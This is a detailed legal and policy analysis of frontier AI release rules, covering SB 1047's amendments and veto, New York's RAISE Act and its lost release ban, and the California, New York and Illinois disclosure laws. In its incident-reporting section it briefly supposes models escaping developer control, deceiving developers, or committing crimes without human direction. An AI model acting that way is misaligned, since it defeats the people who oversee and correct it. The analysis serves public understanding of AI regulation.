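The change from "shall" to "may" should have ended the catch-22 argument, because a developer that did not want to make a forecast could now ignore the question and accept the full duties. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, an explainer posted online that spring, said that developers with a qualifying model could take the exemption or move on to the next step.

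The California Legislature's 16 April text also improved the good-faith error rule. The earlier rule protected the developer only under subdivision (a), so it was unclear whether a developer who made such an error had still broken subdivision (b) by training without the required protections. The new text added that a determination resulting from a reported good-faith error was not "unreasonable". The same amendments extended the perjury clause to the later certificates, after the Judiciary Committee suggested making the filings consistent.

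By June the developer had to file a certificate after its tests whether or not the exemption applied. Under the April texts, the developer had to file only if it did, so the state might not have learned that a model had failed until the annual certificate. The June text also required the safeguards at release to be "informed by the training and testing process", a link the April version had not expressly made.

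The 5 June text also changed the definition of hazardous capability. Under the earlier definition, testers would have compared the harm a person could do with the model to the harm they could do without any covered model. Once covered models became common, that baseline would have described a world that no longer existed. The new baseline assumed that people had access to models that qualified for the exemption. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, welcomed this fix. But it made the definitions circular, because whether a model qualified for the exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, which in turn depended on which other models qualified.

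Mowshowitz was far less happy with another June change, the $100 million cost threshold. It partly replaced the exemption, which small developers no longer needed because the bill did not cover them.

### The Assembly committee removes the exemption

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 before the June changes. The Assembly privacy committee then heard it on 18 June and proposed to remove the exemption for two reasons.

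It first called the timing confusing, because developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the Chamber of Commerce's catch-22 argument, reworded for the exemption, and agreed that developers were in an impossible position. The Senate committee had rejected this argument in April, when the text still said "shall". The argument had since become weaker, because the assessment before training was now optional. Even if the objection had been sound, it was a reason to delete only the step before training, since developers could still have claimed the exemption after testing a finished model.

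The committee also reasoned that the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, so it made "little sense" to exempt some of them. Wiener, however, had told the Senate that the threshold identified models worth testing, and the committee conceded in its analysis that models trained with 10^26 operations might be "completely harmless". Its remedy was the adjustable compute threshold. From 2027, regulations could exempt harmless models as a group, but a developer could no longer exempt a single model by showing that it was safe.

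The committee also wrote that exempt models were not subject to any of the bill's later requirements. This was slightly overstated, because their developers still had to report some safety incidents and publish their prices.

The amendment was only a partial victory for the Chamber of Commerce. Its members no longer faced a question about untrained models, but they lost the only exemption from the protocol, the safeguards and the annual certificates. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on LessWrong, concluded that the removal made the bill more costly without improving safety. thezvi had praised the exemption as protection against false positives, meaning harmless models caught by the compute threshold. Under the exemption, a company behind the frontier only had to point out that its model was weaker than one already known to be safe.

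The essay is right about the cost, at least for companies that spent more than $100 million on compute and still trailed the leaders. But it dismisses the gain in safety too quickly. Under the exemption, a developer could clear a model before training, never test it for dangerous capabilities and release it without facing the (d)(3) bar. The committee's version required every developer of a covered model to assess it before release. It also extended to all covered models the bar on release at unreasonable risk, including the risk that a model might cause harm on its own.

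## Forbidding release at unreasonable risk: SB 1047 from June 2024 to the veto

Wiener accepted the Assembly privacy committee's amendments at the hearing on 18 June, according to a transcript from the news site CalMatters. The committee approved the bill 8–0, and the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved it 9–1 on 2 July, according to LegiScan. With the limited duty exemption gone, two provisions governed the release of a covered model. Section 22603(b) listed what the developer had to do before release, and section 22603(c) forbade release if the risk was unreasonable. Legislators reworded both provisions in August but kept them in the bill that reached Governor Newsom.

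### The duties and the ban

Under subdivision (b) of the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to do four things before using or releasing a model:

- assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
- record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure
- take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
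- take reasonable care to make the model's actions, and any critical harm from them, traceable to the model.

The first two duties made release conditional on testing, while subdivision (c) made it conditional on risk. A developer could have broken (c) even after doing everything (b) required, and one that released a harmless model without testing it would have broken only (b).

Because the ban depended on risk rather than on the capability assessed in (b), a developer could lawfully release a model it had found capable of helping with a biological weapon, if safeguards reduced the risk enough.

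Legislators rewrote the ban twice in the summer of 2024.

| Element | 5 June | Late June and July | August, as enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | "Refrain from initiating" use | "shall not" use or make available | "shall not" use or make available |
| Use by the developer | "commercial, public, or widespread" | "commercially or publicly" | Any purpose except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance |
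| Access for others | Not separately stated | "commercial or public use" | "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use" |
| Harm | An individual "may be able to" cause it | The model "can cause or enable" it | The model "will cause or materially enable" it |

The change from "can" to "will" helped developers. Under "can", an attorney general could have argued that a model with the dangerous knowledge can enable an attack, however well its safeguards work. Under "will", what matters is how likely an attack is with the safeguards in place. The attorney general still did not have to show that harm was probable, because the clause barred an unreasonable *risk* that the model would cause harm, and a 1% chance of mass casualties could have been enough.

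The word "materially" also narrowed the ban. Calvin gives the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous but could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily. In that case, the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm.

Other August changes made the ban stricter. "Foreseeably public" would have covered a developer that sent its weights to a partner it knew was likely to publish them. The July text had excluded harm from any information publicly accessible elsewhere, but the August text excluded it only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. In Calvin's example, a model pieces together instructions for a weapon from obscure virology papers. The harm would count even if every paper were public, because an ordinary person could not have worked out the instructions from them.

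The exception for training and evaluation addressed a complaint from the developer Anthropic (2024). In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July, it warned that the duty to assess a model before "using" it created a "potential catch-22" in which no outsider could test a model until someone had tested it. The August exception depended on the purpose of the use and applied to any user, so an outside laboratory could run its tests before the developer had finished the assessment.

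The same amendment extended the ban to more internal uses. The July version of subdivision (c) barred a developer only from using a dangerous model "commercially or publicly", so a company could have argued that it did not cover experiments in its own research department. The August version covered those experiments unless they were exclusively for training or evaluation.

### The auditor's certificate

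The June amendments would also have required an auditor's certificate for release from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection based this requirement on an existing proposal for optional accreditation. The Frontier Model Division would have accredited auditors for three years at a time, and the auditors would have certified that a developer met its requirements under section 22603.

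Those requirements included the ban in subdivision (c), so a private auditor would have had to decide, before release, whether a model's remaining risk was unreasonable. The certificate provision set no deadline for that decision, so the auditor could have stopped a release by being slow.

The certificate lasted about two weeks. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), which reproduces the successive versions of the bill, shows that legislators replaced it in the July text with an annual audit, also starting in 2028. In August they moved the first audits forward to 2026.

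Under the June text, a developer that finished a model in March 2028 would have had to wait for the certificate before releasing it. Under the July text, the developer could have released the model in March, and the auditor might not have looked at that release until the next annual audit. If the auditor then found a violation, the finding would have gone into a report with recommendations, but the report would not have obliged the developer to withdraw the model.

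The bill's text does not explain the change. A likely reason is that the certificate was hard to reconcile with the privacy committee's assurance that the bill created no licensing regime. The certificate also depended on a profession and a state office to accredit it, neither of which existed yet.

The audit could still have helped enforce the ban. It covered compliance with all of section 22603, and the August text gave the attorney general access to the unredacted report on request. An auditor who thought a model too dangerous could have supplied the evidence for a lawsuit, though only after release.

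Under the August timetable, audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, but the Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors. For up to a year, auditors would have had only unspecified "best practices" to follow. A drafter should make the rules due before the first audit.

### Anthropic's case against enforcement before harm

In its July letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company accepted that future models might enable catastrophes and that companies lacked adequate incentives to prevent them. Its main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a developer for breaking a safety duty before any damage has occurred. Anthropic wrote that under the July text, the state could seek large penalties because a developer's safety and security protocol fell short of a standard.

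Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what the standard should be. Its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was less than a year old and the first in the industry. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting it, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The company argued that a state agency with no experience building frontier models would probably do worse, and that the agency's mistakes might lock the industry into poor practices.

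The letter proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not control its content. Before any harm occurred, the state could act against a developer that failed to adopt or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a defect in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had carried out the attack.

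Anthropic defended this last step by comparing AI developers to laptop makers. It argued that a court would not blame a laptop maker when a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, because the maker could not realistically have stopped it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to investigate foreseeable misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

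The immaturity of the science is a strong argument against detailed rules but a weaker one against the ban in subdivision (c), which prescribed no tests or safeguards and left the developer free to change its methods. But a judge would still have had to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, and would have had only the same immature science to rely on.

Deterrence has problems too. The threat of liability stops growing once the harm exceeds what a company can pay, and a company worth $20 billion cannot pay for $500 billion of damage. Anthropic also presented it as an advantage that skeptics "can choose not to mitigate against risks they don't believe in", at their own peril, but a biological attack would mostly harm other people.

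The letter did not ask legislators to delete subdivision (c). But under its proposal, the state could have acted against a developer that broke the ban before harm occurred only if the risk was both imminent and catastrophic, or if the release also involved a breach of the developer's protocol or a false statement about that protocol.

### What changed in August

Wiener's amendments of 15 August met many of Anthropic's requests, some of them only in part.

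| Anthropic's request in July | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Sharply limit enforcement before harm | Partly met: civil penalties required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions remained available |
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Met, and not only after a catastrophe |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
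| Let the state only raise the compute threshold | Not met: the agency could also lower it |
| Allow outside testing before the assessment is complete | Met |
| Stop requiring exact, reproducible test plans before training | Partly met: developers had to record tests before release, still in repeatable detail |
| Remove references to perjury | Met |
| Remove uniform pricing rules | Met |
| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Not met |
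| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not met |
| Limit whistleblower protection to breaches of the protocol and false statements | Not met, though contractors' duties became lighter |
| Drop the catch-all category of critical harm | Not met |

The best-known amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Under the July text, a developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that following it would not result in a model posing an unreasonable risk, and had to name the tests and results that would give this assurance. Under the August text, the protocol had to describe protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model, and a testing procedure for evaluating the risk with reasonable care.

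Calvin explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. A careful developer that missed a danger nobody in the field knew about could still meet the standard of care, but it would have been harder to say that its protocol had provided assurance.

The change from "reasonable assurance" affected release less than the attention it received might suggest. That standard had applied to the protocol and never to the ban in subdivision (c), which kept its own standard, "unreasonable risk", in August. The August changes to "can", "enable" and the permitted uses mattered more for the ban.

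The amendments mostly solved a practical problem with the timing of the test plan. Anthropic had pointed out that a frontier training run may last several months and that no developer could describe every test in advance. The August text required the developer to identify a general testing procedure before training and record the specific tests before release. A record of what the developer had done is more useful evidence than a plan it might have had good reason to change.

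Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent Newsom a second letter on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway" between its own proposal and the original bill, and concluded that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic valued the duty to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, the clearer standard of care, and the incentive to invest in safety research.

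Anthropic's remaining objections began with the audits. The agency's guidance on protocols was not binding, but its rules for auditors were. Auditors had to judge compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care, and Anthropic feared that the audits could make the guidance compulsory in practice. The concern was fair, since an auditor would probably hesitate to find that a developer had taken reasonable care if the developer had ignored the state's advice.

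The company also objected that the attorney general could seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before harm occurred. This objection mattered most for release, because penalties depended on harm or an imminent risk. If a developer was about to release a dangerous model that posed no imminent threat, an injunction was the state's main way to stop it. Without injunctions, the state could in most cases have used the ban only to punish the developer afterward.

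Amodei expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. The letter also suggested that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. If both forecasts were right, serious misuse could become possible before such rules were in place.

### Other opponents and the supporters' replies

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on the same day that Amodei wrote. It argued that weapons risks were a national security matter that federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not discuss the ban on release. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

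OpenAI preferred a federal law, which Congress would have to pass. Gandhi, writing for Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, called Congress "mired in gridlock" in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the bill's House critics. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time. Congress has not passed such a law so far.

Wiener's broader defense was that the bill turned existing promises into law. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reports that major companies had already agreed with the White House and foreign governments to test their models for dangerous capabilities. This is a good answer to complaints about the cost of the assessments in subdivision (b), but a less complete defense of the ban in subdivision (c). Sixteen companies had committed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but each company would choose its own limits. Under the ban, a court could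 have found a risk unreasonable even if it was within those limits.

Investors and trade groups mostly attacked the bill as a whole. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a coalition acknowledged that the amendments were made in good faith but said they could not fix the "fundamental problem" that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Y Combinator had warned that developers could go to jail, but removing the perjury language largely resolved that complaint.

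Supporters of open-source AI had a more specific worry about release. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, explained it in a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that developers would stop publishing weights if they were liable when someone else misused their models, and that smaller companies would then lose access to models they could not afford to build. She also argued that no one would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time.

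The August text addressed the objection about shutdown by limiting the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled. It could not fully address the objection about publication, because the ban would have been much more likely to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model than from selling access to it through an app. Supporters could reasonably call this the purpose of the ban, but it meant that the bill treated open models less favorably in practice.

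Lofgren also argued that the science was too young, because developers had no standardized evaluations to confirm whether a model could cause a critical harm. But the letter overstated the bill's reliance on future guidance. Lofgren wrote that companies had to "adhere to" the guidance, while the July text only required them to "consider" it.

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. They objected that developers could not completely control what users do and would find it difficult or impossible to "certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' privacy, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The amendments released that day weakened the objection by replacing sworn certifications with statements of compliance. Lofgren and Representative Anna Eshoo still pressed their concerns in a letter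 to the Assembly speaker four days later.

Despite the letters, the Assembly passed the bill 49–15 on 28 August and the Senate gave final approval 29–9 the next day, according to two press releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the key question was whether to base regulation on the cost and computation needed to build a model or on "the system's actual risks". He argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so.

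Newsom's other main objection was that the bill ignored how people used a model, including whether it operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said the bill applied "stringent standards" to basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted a framework based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing that could also keep up with the technology.

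The objection about small models was based on a real gap in the bill, since the $100 million floor was fixed, but that gap is a reason to extend the bill to more models. The veto left both small and large models free of the proposed duties.

The bill used both size and actual risk, so the contrast between them also misdescribes it. Size determined which developers had to test their models. Subdivision (c) then did what Newsom said regulation should do, and made release depend on the risk that the particular model posed with its safeguards in place. A model trained with ten times the threshold could be released if it was safe enough.

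The point about context is stronger, but it fits other harms better. A hospital's use of AI to choose treatments is riskier than a shop's use of the same model to write advertisements, and a law on medical errors or discrimination should distinguish between them. But a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen could ask through an ordinary chat app, outside any high-risk setting. To prevent that misuse, a law has to regulate the model and access to it. The bill also placed its duties on developers, so the shop would have had none unless it did enough costly fine-tuning to become a developer itself.

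Newsom's veto message did not mention the ban on release. He summarized the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and creating a state board, and did not discuss whether "unreasonable risk" was too vague, who should judge it or whether a court should be able to stop a launch. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for proactive guardrails, rather than adopting Anthropic's argument for waiting until harm occurs. He also allowed that a California-only approach might be warranted, contrary to OpenAI's position.

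Newsom's reasoning was closer to Lofgren's. He praised federal work to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", a phrase that also appears word for word in Lofgren's August letter. The match suggests that his office had read the letter, but it does not show that the letter decided the veto. Lofgren welcomed the decision and repeated that any framework should rest on empirical data, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

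Drafters should therefore be careful about citing the veto as a rejection of risk conditions. Newsom's stated reasons would apply equally to a bill that covered the same models but required only published safety plans. They leave open whether he would have signed a release ban with a different scope.

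## Passing the ban and losing it at signature: New York's RAISE Act

Less than nine months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing frontier models when doing so would create an unreasonable risk. Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill, the RAISE Act, and both houses approved it on 12 June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten act, which does not include the ban.

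### The two release provisions

Section 1421 of the passed bill, in the New York State Senate text, required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. Subdivision 2 forbade deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As under SB 1047, a careful developer could still break the ban if its safeguards weren't good enough.

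The bill defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Universities were exempt for academic research. The thresholds for a frontier model were the same as SB 1047's, but the definition also covered smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs, a process called distillation. A distilled model was covered if its compute cost more than $5 million.

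Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime "with no meaningful human intervention". A hacker's use of a model to attack a power grid would probably have fallen outside the definition, however much damage it caused, because a human was directing the attack. Yet the sponsors warned in their statement of intent of AI "used to conduct devastating cyberattacks" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

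The bill would have covered the hypothetical $300 million model whose final outside evaluation is only half finished on launch day. That one training run would have qualified its developer as a large developer.

The safeguards provision probably would not have stopped the launch, since the developer has safeguards and they appear to work. The attorney general would have had an easier case under a nearby duty, which required the developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deployment. The protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test for unreasonable risk. If this developer's protocol called for the expert evaluation before launch, the developer would have launched without following its protocol. The attorney general could have proved that from the dates of the launch and the evaluation, without arguing about how much risk is unreasonable.

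The ban would have been harder to enforce, because the attorney general would have needed to show both that the remaining risk was unreasonable and that a terrorist's attack was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

The bill counted most internal use as deployment, so both provisions could also have applied well before launch. If the company's engineers had used the finished model to write code for other products, the company would have needed the safeguards from the start of that use.

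### What the June amendments removed

Bores introduced the bill on 5 March 2025. Legislators amended it twice in June, each time issuing a new print (New York's term for a numbered version of a bill). The table compares the New York State Senate copy of the introduced bill with the prints of 3 June and 9 June. The legislature passed the 9 June print.

| Provision | March | 3 June | 9 June |
|---|---|---|---|
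| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes, same words | Yes, same words |
| Safeguards before deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protocol before a first large training run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harm by a model acting on its own | "limited human intervention" | "limited human intervention" | "no meaningful human intervention" |
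| Harm by another person | Counts if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely" | Same as March | Counts only if a "probable consequence", among other tests |

The ban's wording never changed, but the 9 June definitions narrowed it considerably. Under the March definitions, the attorney general could have argued that a model able to coach novices makes a biological attack substantially easier, and that argument would have been strong if the developer planned to publish the weights. Under the June definitions, the attorney general would still have had to show, beyond the same evidence, that an attack was a probable consequence.

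Enforcement became weaker too. The audits would have checked compliance with all of section 1421, including the ban, and an employee who thought a model too dangerous would have been protected from retaliation for telling the attorney general. Without the audits or that protection, the attorney general would have depended more on the developer's own documents. Legislators also dropped a rule that would have let courts look past a corporate structure set up to avoid liability.

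The bill's text contains no explanation of why the ban stayed when these provisions were removed. A plausible reason is that the ban would have had little effect on developers' ordinary business. Every large developer would have had to pay for an audit each year, while a developer that believed its models were safe could have ignored the ban. The narrower definition of harm would also have made the ban easier to accept.

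Commentaries often confuse the bill's versions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) correctly reports that the March 2026 amendment removed the ban, but it also lists the audits and whistleblower section among the removals, and both were gone before the legislature voted. Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* also mistakenly includes audits in the passed bill.

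### The argument over the attorney general's discretion

Reason Foundation's complaint about "extraordinary discretion" concerned a standard that the bill left undefined and that only the attorney general could enforce. Private citizens could not sue under the act. The attorney general could seek a fine or an injunction for any breach of section 1421, before anyone was hurt and without showing that harm was imminent. The bill listed no factors for judging the risk, though SB 1047's final text had listed some for reasonable care, and it assigned no agency to explain the standard. The first developer to be sued might not have known what New York considered unreasonable until it read the lawsuit.

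A court would have made the final decision, but that might not have helped a developer about to release a model. If the attorney general threatened to seek an injunction, the company might well have delayed the release rather than fight in court, and the attorney general's view would then have decided the matter without a judge's ruling. This is the best version of the critics' argument, and it applies to most risk conditions that an official can enforce before harm occurs.

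The sponsors defended the standard in more general terms. According to Maginative, Gounardes asked on the Senate floor whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags, and argued that AI should meet the same commonsense standard of care as other risky products. The comparison suits the safeguards provision better than the ban. A seatbelt rule specifies what a carmaker must install, while the RAISE Act left developers to work out how safe a model had to be. The appeal to a standard of care is a better reply, because courts routinely judge whether people behaved reasonably in negligence cases, usually without a statutory list of factors.

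Supporters also argued that the attorney general's role was normal. Tech Oversight's *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul* (2025) said the bill created no new bureaucracy and let the attorney general enforce the rules as in "every other high-risk industry". But in industries such as aviation and medicines, a specialist regulator writes detailed rules first. The letter also described the bill as relying on transparency "rather than prescriptive mandates", which was true of most of the bill but not of the ban. The ban's placement in a section headed "Transparency requirements" encouraged that description.

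The sponsors argued more convincingly that the danger was real. In their June press release on the New York State Senate website, they cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. That is a good reason to limit release in some way, though it doesn't settle who should apply the limit.

The 9 June definitions also addressed part of the criticism, because the attorney general could have acted only against a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage that came through one of the two listed routes. A drafter could limit the attorney general's discretion further by listing the evidence a court should weigh, or by requiring the attorney general to publish guidance before bringing a first case.

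### Hochul's rewrite

The bill did not reach Hochul until 9 December 2025, according to the legislative tracker Open States. By then Newsom had signed California's SB 53, which requires disclosure and has no release ban. This gave Hochul a statute to copy that she would not have had in June.

Her office sent legislators a marked-up bill the same day. It replaced the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State (2025), which obtained a copy. The American Prospect reported that the new text omitted the ban, gave developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report most safety incidents, and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million. Ten days of negotiation followed.

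Hochul's proposal replaced the entire bill, so she didn't need to argue separately against the ban. Her spokesperson declined to discuss the details with Transformer for its article *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One anonymous source told Transformer that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling.

The technology industry publicly asked for uniform rules. Leading the Future, an industry-backed super PAC, ran an advertisement claiming that the act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Its spokesperson told the public radio station WRVO (2025) that the group wanted a consistent national framework. This demand alone threatened the ban, because matching California meant dropping any provision that California lacked. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill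 Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that Hochul's draft would remove key provisions the industry had opposed.

Bores and Gounardes had wanted a stronger law than California's. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reports that during the talks, Gounardes compared the bill to "putting seatbelts in a Lamborghini" and Bores called it critical legislation, but neither would comment on the governor's draft. At first, Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, and legislators found it too weak to accept. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders then strengthened it.

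Legislators got back the 72-hour reporting deadline and a higher maximum fine, $3 million, for repeat violations. The final version also created an office in the Department of Financial Services with power to write rules. Legislators probably won that in the talks too, since Cooley notes that SB 53 gives its administering agency no similar power. They did not get the ban back. The sponsors may have traded it for these gains, or Hochul may have refused to discuss it at all. The result fits both explanations equally well.

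The new office probably cannot restore the ban by regulation. The amendment lets it write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. A ban on release would go beyond both powers, because the act no longer contains a limit on risk that such a rule could implement.

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This resembles the critics' objection to "unreasonable risk", though she was referring to the bill's duties as a whole. She said the agreed changes would require developers to publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria. Her stated objection doesn't fully explain why the ban was removed, because more specific criteria could have fixed a vague risk standard while keeping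 the ban.

The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), called the act "a new floor for AI safety" and said it was won despite millions of dollars of lobbying by large technology companies. Berman and Oberfield judged that the act went no further in substance than SB 53. They were right about release conditions, except that the act requires large developers to file an ownership statement before deploying a model. That requirement has no bearing on whether the model is safe.

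President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December, two days after Hochul's office sent its draft, so the signing can't have prompted the draft. But Trump had announced the order that week, and the prospect of it may have influenced her. Transformer reported that some people were already suggesting SB 53 as a basis for national rules, which gave New York another reason to match it.

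Hochul cited federal inaction mainly as a reason to sign. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn’t care about protecting you from the harms of AI". A statement at the signing, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, described the law as "a unified benchmark among the country’s leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) also welcomed the alignment with California "in the absence of federal action". On these accounts, federal inaction helped justify both passing a state law and copying California's. In their release, the sponsors blamed industry lobbying for the opposition they had faced.

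### Whether the ban ever took effect

When Hochul signed the bill in December, the text that had passed became law, including the ban. The agreement to remove the ban was a political commitment, and the text did not change until a second act amended it. *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*, a summary of the signed act by the law firm Orrick, therefore lists the prohibition on deployment among the act's terms.

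The passed bill took effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The Senate passed the second act on 28 January and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, but it did not reach the governor until 20 March, and she signed it on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The ban was therefore in effect for eight days, from 19 to 26 March.

Other records mostly support this reading. Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* reproduces the old section 1421, including the ban, and marks it effective on 19 March. The law firm Alston & Bird gave the same date. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) also recorded that the act took effect that day, but described the duties in the amended version, which Hochul had not yet signed.

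However, New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026) omits the RAISE Act from its March list, which includes several other laws that take effect on 19 March. The list may be selective, and in any case it can't override the effective date in the statute.

The chapter amendment, in the New York State Senate text, ends the ban in two steps. Section 3 took effect as soon as Hochul signed, and moved the original act's effective date from the ninetieth day to 1 January 2027. Section 2 takes effect on the same date as the original act, and repeals the old article and replaces it with the new one. Read literally, the amendment suspended the ban on 27 March 2026 and will repeal it on 1 January 2027, when it would otherwise have come back into force.

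A lawyer could argue that the original act had taken effect in March, so the repeal took effect then too. On either reading, the ban would have no force after 27 March. The current statute, New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), shows the new section without the ban and gives 1 January 2027 as its effective date. Therefore, neither the old ban nor the new disclosure duties were in force in New York on 5 December 2026.

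During those eight days in March, a large developer would have broken the law by deploying a model in New York that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general would have had an awkward case, since both houses had already voted to repeal the ban. Section 3 changed the effective date but did not address earlier violations, so a later suit would have depended on New York's general rules about repealed and amended statutes. Legislators could have avoided the problem by giving the original bill a fixed effective date late in 2026, leaving time to pass the amendment first.

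## Requiring disclosure at release: the laws of California, New York and Illinois

Hochul copied text from SB 53, which Wiener wrote after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Illinois also followed SB 53 in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three laws require a developer to publish information and to follow a safety plan that it writes itself, but none limits how dangerous a released model may be. On 5 December 2026 only California's law was in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois framework and audit duties start a year later.

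### What a developer must do

The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and its review of test results "as part of the decision to deploy".

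"Approaches" is a weak verb because the company must explain how it decides on a release but need not adopt any rule that would stop one. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's four verbs but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. New York's attorney general would therefore have a better case against a vague framework, but still could not require a limit.

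Developers must also publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must list basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. Because "concurrently" allows publication at launch, officials may have no time to read the report before the model is released.

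California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the 72-hour deadline "a marked departure" from California. All three states define incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. If a model escaped and damaged only computers, the developer would usually not have to report it unless the damage reached catastrophic scale or the model had deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

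| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Only if the framework sets a condition |
| Publish a report at deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only until the report is ready |
| Report incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No |
| Report incidents with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No |
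| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | No |
| File an ownership statement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the company files and pays |
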